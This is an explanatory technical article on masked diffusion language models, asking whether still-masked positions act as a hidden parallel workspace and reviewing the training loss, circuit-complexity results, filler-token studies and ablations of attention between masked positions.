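# Masked positions as a parallel workspace in diffusion language models

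## How masked diffusion models work, and what using a workspace would mean

A masked diffusion language model writes text by filling in blanks. It starts from a row of placeholders, called mask tokens, and replaces them with actual tokens (words or pieces of words) over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. Most well-known language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model processes the whole row at every pass and computes a vector of numbers for each blank, even those it will not fill until much later. The role of these vectors is an open question. They may hold intermediate results that help the model fill other blanks, much as someone solving a puzzle pencils candidates into empty squares. Or they may be by-products, and the model may fill each blank using only the visible text.

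Some masked diffusion models now come close to autoregressive models of similar size. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* (2026), iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model from Renmin University and ByteDance, averages 63.9 on standard benchmarks, against 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B, but falls ten points behind after instruction tuning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models are also used in production. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, is a diffusion language model without masked positions. It starts from random tokens and keeps revising them, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma* developer guide, so the question of whether masked positions serve as a workspace does not apply to it in this form.

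### Random masking and the training loss

The now-standard formulation comes from Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Training needs ordinary text and a way to damage it. Take a clean sequence $x_0$ of $L$ tokens and draw a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1. Then replace each token with the mask token $m$ with probability $t$, independently of all the others:

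$$q(x_t^i \mid x_0^i)=\begin{cases}1-t & \text{if } x_t^i = x_0^i\\[2pt] t & \text{if } x_t^i = m\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t^i$ is what position $i$ holds after masking. At $t = 0.3$, about 30 tokens in a 100-token passage are masked, and at $t = 1$ all of them are. Diffusion researchers call this the forward process, by analogy with image models, which add noise to a picture and train a network to remove it. The formula uses the simplest schedule for the probability that a token stays unmasked, but Sahoo and colleagues allow any schedule.

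The network then has to restore what the masking removed. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x_t^i=m}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the original token at position $i$. The sum runs over masked positions only. Visible positions add nothing, because the model simply copies their tokens. A sequence at rate $t$ has about $tL$ blanks, and the factor $1/t$ stops the heavily masked sequences from dominating the average merely because they have more of them.

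This is close to the fill-in-the-blank task used to train BERT, an earlier text encoder. Sahoo and colleagues showed that a weighted average of the fill-in-the-blank losses over all masking rates gives a bound on the probability the model assigns to the text, so an encoder trained on that average can generate text. Two other groups reached a similar simplified loss at about the same time as Sahoo and colleagues. Austin and colleagues had published a more general framework in 2021, in which masking was one of several kinds of noise. Careful engineering of the training accounted for the largest part of the improvement over the 2021 results. On the One Billion Words benchmark, Sahoo and colleagues' model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on unseen text, where lower is better) of at most 23.00, compared with 20.86 for an autoregressive model.

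The loss gives every masked position its own training target, so training pushes the network to compute something about each one, whether or not that computation affects the predictions at other masked positions.

### Inside one pass of the network

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) write out its computation layer by layer in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The network first turns the token at each position into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors, and a position's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there. Within each block, self-attention adds to each position's hidden state a weighted sum of information from the hidden states at other positions, with weights that the network computes from the states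 themselves. A feed-forward sublayer then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last block, an output layer converts every hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary.

Attention is thus the only channel between positions. In an autoregressive model, a position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. In a standard masked diffusion model, every position can attend to every other, so a masked position can use the hidden states of other masked positions as well as those of visible ones. Attention from one masked position to another is called mask-to-mask attention.

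He, Welleck and Fried (2026) point out in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* that all masked positions share one embedding and differ only in their position signal. Before the first block, a masked position therefore encodes only that it is masked and where it is in the sequence. The network computes anything it holds later from the visible text. Other masked positions therefore can't give the target position (the masked position being predicted) any information that the visible text lacks, and a predictor with unlimited computation would gain nothing from reading them.

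A transformer has a limited number of blocks, and circuit-complexity results put precise limits on what a fixed depth can compute. Within those limits, a neighbouring masked position can help the target by providing a result it has already computed. Attention in each block reads the hidden states produced by the previous block, so a masked position needs at least one block to gather information and compute a result, and the target can use that result only in a later block. In a network with a single block, applied once, the other masked positions have no computed results for the target to use.

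### Filling the blanks, and what disappears between steps

To generate text, the model starts with a mask token in every position it has to fill. Any prompt stays visible throughout. The network processes the partly masked sequence and predicts a probability distribution for every masked position at once. A sampler, the procedure around the network, then turns some of these predictions into tokens and leaves the other positions masked. Together, the network pass and the filling of positions are called a denoising step. The network then runs again on the updated sequence.

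The unmasking order may be fixed in advance or adaptive. A common adaptive rule fills the blank whose most likely token has the highest probability. In the standard formulation, a token stays once the sampler has placed it. Some samplers also turn filled tokens back into masks. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the term "remasking" only for this step.

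The model makes far more predictions than it keeps. Filling an empty 9×9 Sudoku grid one cell at a time takes 81 steps. The model predicts 81 cells in the first step, 80 in the second, and so on down to one, for a total of 3,321 predictions, of which it keeps 81. He et al. call a position a latent token at a given step if the model predicts it without filling it and the target can read it.

The model predicts all the blanks in one pass, but the sampler draws each token separately. Suppose two neighbouring blanks must hold a 1 and a 2, in either order. The right prediction for each blank gives both digits a 50% chance. If the sampler fills both blanks in the same step, it writes the same digit twice half the time. Mask-to-mask attention cannot prevent this, because the draw happens after the last block has finished. This is why output gets worse when a sampler fills several tokens per step,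 and why He and colleagues fill one at a time in their experiments.

Once the sampler has made its choices, the standard procedure discards every hidden state. Several groups have described this loss independently. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "Information Island" problem, in which each step depends only on the current masked sequence. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonoyer, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "hard reset", since the model treats each partly masked sequence as a fresh prediction problem. The companion walkthrough from UMass IESL, *Learned Relay Representations*, adds that the discarded states include those at still-masked positions, which the next pass has to rebuild from scratch.

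A shortcut in the sampler of Sahoo and colleagues shows how complete the reset is. With many small steps and a random order, some steps fill no blank at all. If the network receives no signal about the time step, the next pass would then produce exactly the same output as the last one, so the sampler can reuse the old output and skip the pass. Running the network again on an unchanged sequence gains nothing. (Some faster samplers do store parts of the attention computation and reuse them, and the groups who named the problem have built models that carry hidden states forward on purpose. The standard model does neither.)

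Masked positions can help one another only within a single denoising step. Suppose the hidden state at a masked position represents the digit 2 at step 5. If the sampler leaves that position masked, the network has to compute the 2 again at step 6. If the sampler fills in the 2, it becomes visible text that later predictions can use directly.

### Three explanations of a correct prediction

When a model predicts the right token at a target position, the simplest explanation is *shallow prediction*. The visible tokens nearly determine the answer, so the model needs only a little computation and no intermediate results from other masked positions. For example, a model can probably fill a blank after "salt and" in a recipe this way. Such cases are common in ordinary text, so a model could score well on average without doing anything elaborate at its masked positions.

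Some evidence suggests that depth matters in general. Zhong and colleagues applied the output layer of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 32 blocks, to hidden states from every layer and compared the resulting tokens with the model's final text. Early layers gave few matches and late layers many more, at both masked and visible positions. Removing two consecutive blocks lowered average accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 70% to 48.8%, and removing four lowered it to 28.8%. This is weak evidence against shallow prediction, because the test used only ten problems and a network trained with all its blocks may break when some are removed, even if the task is easy. The layer-by-layer readings have a similar flaw, because an early layer may already hold the answer in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

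Even a firm result on depth would leave open where the deep computation takes place. It could be *own-position computation*, in which the target's own hidden state takes in information from the visible text, combines it, and takes in more at the next block, reaching the answer over many layers without using any other masked position. This kind of computation is limited because a single vector has to hold the whole calculation.

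The third explanation is *workspace use*. Another masked position computes an intermediate result, the target position receives it through attention, and the prediction causally depends on it, so a different result would have changed the prediction. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "masks as workspace" and distinguishes what masked positions could do for a model from what a trained model does with them. A workspace is appealing because it is parallel. Fifty masked positions can each compute an intermediate result in the same few transformer blocks, and the target can then use all fifty.

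The causal condition is the most important part of that definition. He and colleagues argue that latent tokens learn meaningful representations because training requires each of them to predict its own token. That is plausible, but it also means that masked positions will contain useful-looking information whether or not any other position uses it, so finding the information there does not prove that the model uses them as a workspace. The three explanations are also compatible, since the same model may fill one blank by a shallow association and the next with help from a dozen other blanks.

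Visible positions could also serve as a workspace. They too have a hidden state at every layer, and that state need not represent only the visible token. The hidden state at a comma, or at a given digit in a puzzle, can hold an intermediate result just as the state at a masked position can. He and colleagues trained a model whose masked positions cannot attend to each other, but its visible positions still attend to one another and its masked positions still attend to all of them, so a workspace made of visible positions would remain available. In a standard model, information can also travel indirectly from a masked position to the target, because a visible position can attend to the masked one and the target can then attend to the visible position. Cutting mask-to-mask attention in such a model leaves this indirect path open.

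### A 4×4 Sudoku

A small puzzle shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart from outside. In a 4×4 Sudoku each row, each column and each 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4 once. Three digits are visible, and the target is the cell with the question mark:

```
 ?  .  |  3  4
 .  .  |  .  .
-------+-------
 .  1  |  .  .
 .  .  |  .  .
```

The answer is 1. Row 1 is missing a 1 and a 2. Column 2 already has a 1 in row 3, so the second cell of row 1 is 2 and the first is 1.

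A network could follow that argument literally by using the second cell, which is also blank, as a workspace. In an early block, that cell's hidden state reads the 3, the 4 and the 1 and comes to represent a 2. In a later block, the target reads this 2, together with the 3 and the 4 from the visible cells, which leaves 1 as the only possible digit.

But the same three clues yield the answer without the second cell's value. Row 1 must have a 1. Columns 3 and 4 hold other digits in that row, and column 2 has its 1 further down, so the 1 must go in column 1. The target can attend to all three clues directly. If one round of attention and one feed-forward sublayer are enough to turn them into a 1, the prediction is shallow. If the target's hidden state first narrows the options to 1 and 2, and only brings in the clue from column 2 some blocks later, the prediction comes from own-position computation.

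The model could also work out at the visible 1 in row 3 that the top row's 1 belongs in column 1. The hidden state there can combine the 3 and the 4 in row 1 with its own column to represent this conclusion. The target then gets the conclusion by attending to a visible position, which works even in a model without mask-to-mask attention.

All these routes put a 1 in the first cell, and any of them can do so with high confidence, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Finding a 2 in the second cell's hidden state would not show this either, because the model is trained to predict that cell's digit anyway. A researcher can distinguish the routes only by intervening, for example by overwriting the second cell's hidden state partway through the pass and checking whether the prediction for the first cell changes.

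The unmasking order can also help a model reach the right answer. If an adaptive sampler fills the second cell first, the top row is blank, 2, 3, 4 at the next step, and the target is trivial to fill in. The model has then written the intermediate result into the text. A model that solves whole puzzles this way may need no hidden workspace, so experiments that fix the order are more informative about computation within a step than those that leave it free.

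With three clues, the direct route takes little computation, so there is little reason for training to favour the detour through the second cell. In a hard 9×9 puzzle, one cell may depend on a long chain of others, and reading partial results already computed at other blanks looks more efficient than the direct route. We might therefore expect training to favour this method, but a trained network may not use it.

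### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to establish how a model arrives at its output, and the text itself is one of the easiest sources of evidence to obtain. When a model writes out its reasoning before an answer, a reader can at least inspect the steps. He and colleagues compare latent tokens with this kind of written reasoning, since both are intermediate steps that make the answer easier to predict, but nobody can read the latent tokens. If the model does use masked positions as a workspace, the finished text leaves out part of the computation that produced it, and so does a complete log of when the sampler filled each blank. A researcher could also record the predictions that the sampler discards, since the model computes them for every blank at every step. That record would show what each blank was likely to hold, but not which blanks the model used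 to predict the target.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes masked models as a natural setting for interpretability work because the mask token provides a learned neutral baseline for measuring an input's effect, and generation in any order allows clean interventions. If a model kept hidden results at masked positions, a researcher would at least know where to look for them and could try changing them.

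## What theory says extra positions can compute

Theorists first studied blank positions in ordinary transformers, asking what a network gains when meaningless filler symbols follow its input. Their results are relevant to masked diffusion models because a masked position also starts with no content beyond its place in the sequence. The results are proofs about what a network of a given shape could compute with ideal weights, while the evidence about which weights training produces comes from experiments.

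### Padding adds width and looping adds depth

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses two ways of giving a transformer more computation without more parameters. *Padding* appends blank tokens to the input, which adds positions that work in parallel and can each store a result. *Looping* applies the same group of blocks several times in a row, so each round can build on the one before. A transformer that uses both is called a padded looped transformer.

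Theorists measure the gain by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that compute a yes-or-no answer from a string of bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and size at most polynomial in the input length $N$. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows gates that test whether more than a set number of their inputs are 1. The classes $\mathsf{AC}^d$ and $\mathsf{TC}^d$ allow the depth to grow like $(\log N)^d$. Together, the classes for all $d$ make up $\mathsf{NC}$, the problems that a parallel computer can solve quickly.

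Suppose the task is to decide whether an input of 20 tokens contains three positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ that jointly satisfy some condition. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one padding token for each choice of the three positions, or $20^3 = 8{,}000$ in total. Each padding token uses attention to retrieve its three input tokens and then evaluates the condition, in parallel with the others. To check whether some $i$ works for a given $j$ and $k$, a padding token then attends equally to the 20 padding tokens that share its $j$ and $k$. If the condition holds at $c$ of them, the attention average is $c/20$, and a feedforward layer checks whether that exceeds $1/40$. A more deeply nested condition requires more layers, and each additional variable multiplies the number of padding tokens by the input length.

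With polynomial padding and a fixed number of layers, such transformers solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With $(\log N)^d$ loops as well, they solve exactly those in $\mathsf{TC}^d$. The proofs assume an idealised attention that averages over only the best-matching positions, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Padding can't replace depth, however. Most complexity theorists believe that deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no polynomial number of blanks would let a fixed-depth transformer solve this problem. A looped transformer can solve it because each loop can double the length of the paths it has found, and about ten loops are enough for 1,000 nodes.

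London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, give a more concrete picture of what a blank position might hold. They assign one blank to every gate of a circuit and one to every wire. Two transformer layers then compute one circuit layer. The first copies known values onto the wire positions, and the second combines them at the gate positions. The hidden state at a blank position is thus an intermediate result of the circuit, the output of a particular gate.

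### Masked diffusion models as padded looped transformers

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, connected this theory to text diffusion. Write $\mathrm{MDM}[T,P]$ for the problems that masked diffusion models can solve in $T$ denoising steps with $P$ output positions, and $\mathrm{PLT}[T,P]$ for those that padded looped transformers can solve with $T$ loops and $P$ padding tokens. Svete and Sabharwal proved that

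$$\mathrm{MDM}[T,P]\subseteq \mathrm{PLT}[T,P]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{PLT}[T,P]\subseteq \mathrm{MDM}[T,(N+P)\,D],$$

where $D$ is the width of the looped transformer, meaning how many numbers each hidden state contains. A padded looped transformer can therefore imitate a masked diffusion model without extra loops or positions. The reverse imitation takes no extra steps but needs $D$ times as many positions.

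The equivalence holds for finite precision (a fixed number of bits per number), logarithmic width, and padding that is polynomial in the input length. Logarithmic width is just enough to give every position a distinct address, and it keeps the factor $D$ small. A single simple procedure must also generate the networks for all input lengths, which prevents hiding answers in the weights. The looped transformer receives random noise at each loop to match a sampler's random draws.

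The factor $D$ arises because a looped transformer passes its hidden states from one loop to the next, whereas a standard masked diffusion model passes only tokens between steps. To imitate the looped transformer, the diffusion model has to write every number in every hidden state into the sequence as a token. Applied literally, this construction would need 786,432 output positions for a network with 1,024 positions and hidden states of 768 numbers, the size that Lee and colleagues trained on web text.

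So when the number of denoising steps grows, the model in this equivalence uses text as its workspace. It stores intermediate results by filling in positions and reads them back as visible tokens, much as the adaptive sampler did with the second cell of the small Sudoku. With a constant number of steps and polynomially many positions, Svete and Sabharwal's models solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, the same class that London and Kanade reached with constant-precision transformers and blank tokens. The two results match because a single denoising step over many masks is one pass of a padded transformer.

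The extra power of further steps also depends on the unmasking order. Svete and Sabharwal give their model a planner, a component that chooses which positions to fill and may overwrite tokens already placed. They show that confidence-based unmasking can replace the planner, and that a model that never overwrites tokens can compensate with more output positions. If the order is instead uniformly random, and the network predicts every token perfectly whichever tokens are visible, the gain disappears and the model can't compute anything outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$. This is because the sampler might choose the answer's position first, and the network would then have to compute the answer from the input alone in one pass.

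### Fewer steps than a chain of thought

Svete and Sabharwal also compared masked diffusion with chain of thought, in which an autoregressive model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A masked diffusion model can imitate $T$ such steps by filling one position at a time, but the proof uses $T+(N+T)^2$ positions, which is 40,100 positions for an input of 100 tokens and 100 steps of reasoning. The squared term arises because left-to-right attention is hard to imitate with attention that runs both ways, and a masked diffusion model with left-to-right attention would avoid it. Conversely, a chain of thought that writes many tokens at once can imitate a masked diffusion model with $L$ layers in the same number of steps, but it needs $LT(N+P)$ tokens, partly because it has to rewrite the whole sequence after every step.

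With only about $\log N$ steps, masked diffusion models are provably stronger than chain of thought, under the standard assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and the parallel class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ. Suppose each of 1,024 instructions rearranges five cups in a row, and the task is to find their final order. A parallel method combines neighbouring pairs of instructions into 512 rearrangements, then combines those into 256, and reaches the overall result after ten rounds and 1,023 combinations. A masked diffusion model can solve problems of this kind in about $\log N$ steps with about $N$ output positions, while a chain of thought needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

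This comparison counts passes of the network, and each pass of a masked diffusion model processes every position, so fewer passes may not mean less computation. Parallelism is unlikely to help at all with some problems. Svete and Sabharwal give linear programming and evaluating an arbitrary circuit as examples, assuming that $\mathsf{NC}$ does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. They expect an ordinary autoregressive model with a chain of thought to solve these problems more efficiently.

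### Finding a clique in one step

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues give a construction that runs entirely within one denoising step, which makes it the most direct theoretical case for masked positions as a hidden workspace. The task is to decide whether a graph with $n$ vertices contains a clique of size $k$, meaning a set of $k$ vertices in which every pair shares an edge.

The input represents the graph as $n^2$ visible tokens, one for each ordered pair of vertices $(a,b)$, each holding a bit $A_{a,b}$ that is 1 if $(a,b)$ is an edge. Then $n^k$ masked positions follow, one for each ordered list of $k$ vertices, plus one more for the answer. The model then works in three stages.

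1. The masked position for the list $(v_1,\dots,v_k)$ uses one attention head for each pair of vertices in its list. The head finds the visible token for that pair and copies its edge bit.
2. A feedforward layer at the same position combines the bits with an AND and checks that no vertex occurs twice:

$$c_{v}=\bigwedge_{r<s}A_{v_r,v_s}\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r<s}[\,v_r\neq v_s\,]$$

3. The answer position attends to all $n^k$ results and combines them with an OR.

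Suppose $k=3$ and the graph has four vertices, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. There are $4^3=64$ masked slots. The slot for $(1,2,3)$ reads three edge bits, all 1, and stores a 1. The slot for $(1,3,4)$ stores a 0 because there is no edge between 1 and 4, and the slot for $(1,1,2)$ stores a 0 because it repeats a vertex. Six slots store a 1, one for each order of the triangle's vertices, so the answer position outputs yes.

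This fully counts as workspace use because changing the relevant slots' results would change the answer. The slots never need to attend to one another, so the only mask-to-mask attention is from the answer position to the slots. A fixed number of layers is enough for any fixed $k$, however large the graph.

### Why a model without the slots fails, and at what size

To show that the slots are necessary, Lee and colleagues compare this model with one that receives only the graph tokens. They assume that a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate the model without slots with size $O(N^C)$ for some constant $C$. The input length $N$ is of order $n^2$, so the circuit has size $O(n^{2C})$. Benjamin Rossman proved in 2008 that constant-depth circuits for the $k$-clique problem need a size that grows faster than $n^{k/4}$. When $k>8C$, $k/4$ is greater than $2C$, so the circuit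 is too small for large enough graphs and the model without slots can't solve the problem.

The bound applies to the whole network without slots, including any intermediate results stored at the visible edge tokens. For large $k$ and at the given depth, it therefore rules out both own-position computation and a workspace made of visible positions, whereas most experiments on trained models cannot rule out both.

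However, the lower bound applies only at sizes far beyond those used in practice. With $n=10$ and $k=3$, the construction needs 1,000 slots. Adding 100 edge tokens and the answer gives 1,101 positions, slightly more than the 1,024 in Lee and colleagues' web-text models, but the lower bound does not apply at $k=3$. Even if $C=1$, $k$ must be at least 9, which requires $10^9$ slots at $n=10$. Assuming $C=1$ is also optimistic, since attention compares every pair of positions and a direct simulation would need at least on the order of $N^2$ gates. With $C=2$, $k$ must be at least 17. The smallest graph that can contain a clique of that size has 17 vertices, and the construction would use $17^{17}$ slots for it, or about $8\times10^{20}$.

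Most of the billion slots at $n=10$ are redundant. Ten vertices contain only ten different sets of nine, and the other slots repeat a vertex or list the same set in another order, so a layout without this redundancy would need only ten slots. Rossman's theorem concerns how fast the required workspace grows with $n$ when $k$ stays fixed, and dropping the redundant orderings does not change that rate. The theorem gives no reason to think that a model needs a large workspace for a small graph or a 9×9 Sudoku.

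The circuit assumption is reasonable for models whose precision, the number of bits per value, stays constant as inputs grow, but open for models whose precision grows with input length. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any unpadded transformer. At constant precision, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough, and Rossman's theorem applies. London and Kanade proved by a similar counting argument that blank tokens strictly add power in this setting, if each input length may have its own unrelated network. With growing precision, the circuit needs threshold gates. No one has proved that a larger polynomial size always lets those circuits solve more problems, so Svete and colleagues only conjecture that padding is necessary in this case.

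At ordinary input lengths, the growing-precision result may describe deployed networks as well as the constant-precision result does. Although these networks use a fixed number of bits, 16 bits are enough to number far more than the few thousand positions in a typical input.

### What training would have to find

Lee and colleagues offer the construction as an illustration and say that it does not characterise typical behaviour. To study typical behaviour, they use a trained looped model and Sudoku puzzles. Several features of the construction make it unlikely that training would produce it.

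The network has to know which list of vertices belongs to which slot. The proof supplies this by hand, through the position signal. Slot number $t$ receives the vertices

$$v_r(t)=1+\left\lfloor\frac{t-1}{n^{r-1}}\right\rfloor \bmod n,$$

so that with $n=10$, slot 346 is responsible for vertices 6, 5 and 4. The trained models in the same work use rotary encodings, a general-purpose signal of position that contains no such table. A network would have to learn the division and the remainder itself. Svete and Sabharwal rely on similar position signals in their own proofs, because finite-precision transformers cannot compute these operations. They treat learnability as an open question, and suggest that the planning their constructions need would be hard for a transformer to learn.

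Another difficulty is that the amount of padding is a free choice in the theory, but in a masked diffusion model the number of masked positions depends on how much text is left to write. A hard question with a one-word answer leaves hardly any masked positions, unless someone adds more.

Svete and Sabharwal point out one advantage of masked diffusion training over training a padded looped transformer. The looped transformer receives a training signal only for its final answer, so it has to learn useful intermediate steps without direct supervision and may fail to use its loops at all. A masked diffusion model is trained on partly masked sequences, which trains it directly on many sub-tasks. Whether it learns from these sub-tasks to store anything useful for other positions depends on the data.

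### Filler tokens in small trained models

Some of the best evidence on what models learn to compute with extra positions comes from autoregressive models that receive blank tokens between a question and its answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must say whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because their first digits sum to 10 and so do their second digits.

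Twelve inputs contain 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so an efficient method adds up each pair and then looks for a third input that cancels the sum. Each dot's hidden state could store the sum of one pair. On lists of twelve, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but 66% without them, even after five times as many passes over the training data. Pfau and colleagues regard 66% as near chance. On lists of six, the model could learn the task with or without dots, so the extra positions helped only when the problem was hard enough.

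To check that the dots' hidden states mattered, Pfau and colleagues froze a model trained on lists of fourteen inputs with 184 dots, then retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available and reached 98% with about 60% of them, or about 110. This matches the proposed method fairly well, since fourteen inputs form 91 pairs. The retrained layer might have computed part of the answer itself, so they ran the same test on a model trained for an easier version of the task that needs no filler, and it reached perfect accuracy with only 2% of the dots. The frozen layers in the first model therefore probably stored useful results at the dots, although the test doesn't show that those results were sums of pairs.

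These results depended on a particular kind of training data. In half of the successful model's examples, a written chain of thought replaced the dots and listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than with no dots. Examples of a more natural chain of thought, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, did not teach the model to use the dots either. The four-layer network could represent the solution in every case, but in most cases training did not find it. The k-clique argument also establishes only that a solution exists, so training might fail to find that one too.

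London and Kanade report that two-layer transformers learned to compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) when given pause tokens, but appeared unable to learn it without them.

### Pause and filler tokens in language models

Models trained on ordinary text gave mixed results. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, but those models had not been trained with filler. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a special pause token at random places in the pretraining text and excluded from the loss every prediction whose correct answer was a pause. According to London and Kanade, the model could use up to 50 pauses before responding and improved on benchmarks that included commonsense questions and grade-school mathematics. The higher scores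 show that the pauses helped, but not what the model computed at them.

More recent models seem to benefit from filler without special pause training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four families of tasks with well-defined intermediate values. The prompts included five worked examples that also contained filler. On 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task that asks for the position of a letter after two reasoning steps, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%.

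Filler placed before the question gave no improvement. In an autoregressive model, those positions can't attend to the question, so they can't compute anything about it. This counts against the idea that a longer prompt helps in general, and fits the idea that the model works on the question at the filler positions. The gains are modest, though, and much smaller than a small model's jump to 100% on a task designed for filler.

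How far this carries over to masked diffusion depends largely on the training signal. When several pause tokens appear in a row, the pause-token loss gives only the last one its own prediction to learn. The others improve only through their effect on later tokens. He and colleagues likewise found that untrained extra positions do not help. In a diffusion model's training text, by contrast, every masked position has its own target. In some tasks, such as Sudoku, those targets are also intermediate results for other positions, like the written sums of pairs in 3SUM. A word in ordinary prose may narrow down its neighbours, but it seldom records a step in a calculation, such as whether vertices 6, 5 and 4 form a clique.

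## Training models whose masked positions cannot read each other

If masked positions use each other's intermediate results, a model trained without access to those results should do worse. He et al. tested this on puzzles, using small transformers whose masked positions could not read each other. They also built a model with an adjustable number of masked positions that the target reads, and autoregressive models that predict more tokens than they write.

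### Three attention rules

Let $A_{ij}=1$ if the attention rule allows position $i$ to read the hidden state at position $j$, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Let $C$ be the set of visible positions and $M$ the set of masked ones. In a standard masked diffusion model, $A_{ij}=1$ for every pair.

In the *semi-independent* model, a masked position reads only the visible positions and itself:

$$A_{ij}=1\quad\text{if } j\in C \text{ or } i=j.$$

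The *semi-causal* model puts the masked positions in a sequence, and each one also reads the masked positions that come before it:

$$A_{ij}=1\quad\text{if } j\in C,\ \text{or if } i,j\in M \text{ and } j\le i.$$

He and colleagues took this second rule from *Esoteric Language Models* (Sahoo, Yang et al., 2025), which used causal attention to speed up generation.

| Model | What a visible position reads | What the target reads | Latent tokens |
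|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every position | Every position | All other masked positions |
| Semi-independent | Visible positions | Visible positions and itself | None |
| Semi-causal | Visible positions | Visible positions, itself and earlier masked positions | Depends on the target's place in the sequence |

Under both new rules, visible positions can't read masked ones, so masked positions can't affect each other indirectly through visible ones. In the semi-independent model, the hidden states at other masked positions therefore can't affect the target at all. But the rule removes two kinds of attention at once, so a drop in accuracy may not come only from losing mask-to-mask attention.

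The practical advantage of such a model is speed. Since the other masked positions can't affect the target, the sampler can leave them out of the pass. When filling an empty 9×9 grid one cell at a time in a fixed order, the semi-independent model processes 3,321 positions in total, compared with 6,561 for a standard model, which processes all 81 at every step.

### Accuracy with and without mask-to-mask attention

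He and colleagues trained a standard and a semi-independent model on each of three tasks. In Sudoku, the model completes a 9×9 puzzle. In Zebra, it uses clues about a row of houses to determine which attributes belong to which house. In Countdown, it combines five given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number. The Sudoku and Zebra networks had six blocks and 21.5 million parameters, and the Countdown networks had three blocks and 6.4 million. Both kinds of model used the same loss function in training, so every masked position still had to predict its own token even where no other position could read it.

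The sampler filled the blanks either in a random order or in an adaptive one, choosing the most confident prediction among eight candidate blanks.

| Task | Standard, adaptive order | Semi-independent, adaptive order | Standard, random order | Semi-independent, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Zebra | 96.9% | 71.5% | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 27.3% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

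The standard model did better in all six comparisons. The clearest case is Zebra with an adaptive order, where the failure rate was 3.1% with mask-to-mask attention and 28.5% without it. The standard model also did better with a random order, where the model's confidence doesn't affect which blank is filled next. This rules out the explanation that masked positions only help the sampler choose the next blank.

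The semi-independent model kept most of the standard model's accuracy on Sudoku. It solved 85% as many puzzles with an adaptive order, which lets a model leave hard cells until more of the grid is visible, and a third as many with a random order. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, which exaggerates small differences when accuracy is low. If a puzzle has 50 blanks, each with the same independent chance of error, the standard model's scores correspond to an error rate per blank of 0.4% with an adaptive order and 4.1% with a random one. The semi-independent model's correspond to 0.8% and 6.2%. By this rough estimate, removing attention between masked positions multiplied errors by about 1.7 with an adaptive order and 1.5 with a random one, so the Sudoku scores give little reason to think that this attention matters more in a random order.

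He and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction relies on joint reasoning about the blanks that the sampler leaves unfilled. The accuracies support a weaker claim, that small models are more accurate when they can use mask-to-mask attention throughout training. The two networks were trained separately and may have learned different algorithms. Training would have favored any effective substitute for mask-to-mask attention in the semi-independent network, such as computing within each masked position over its six blocks or storing intermediate results at visible positions. A good substitute would keep the accuracy gap on Sudoku, measured at 12 points, small even if the standard model relied on other masked positions for every cell it filled.

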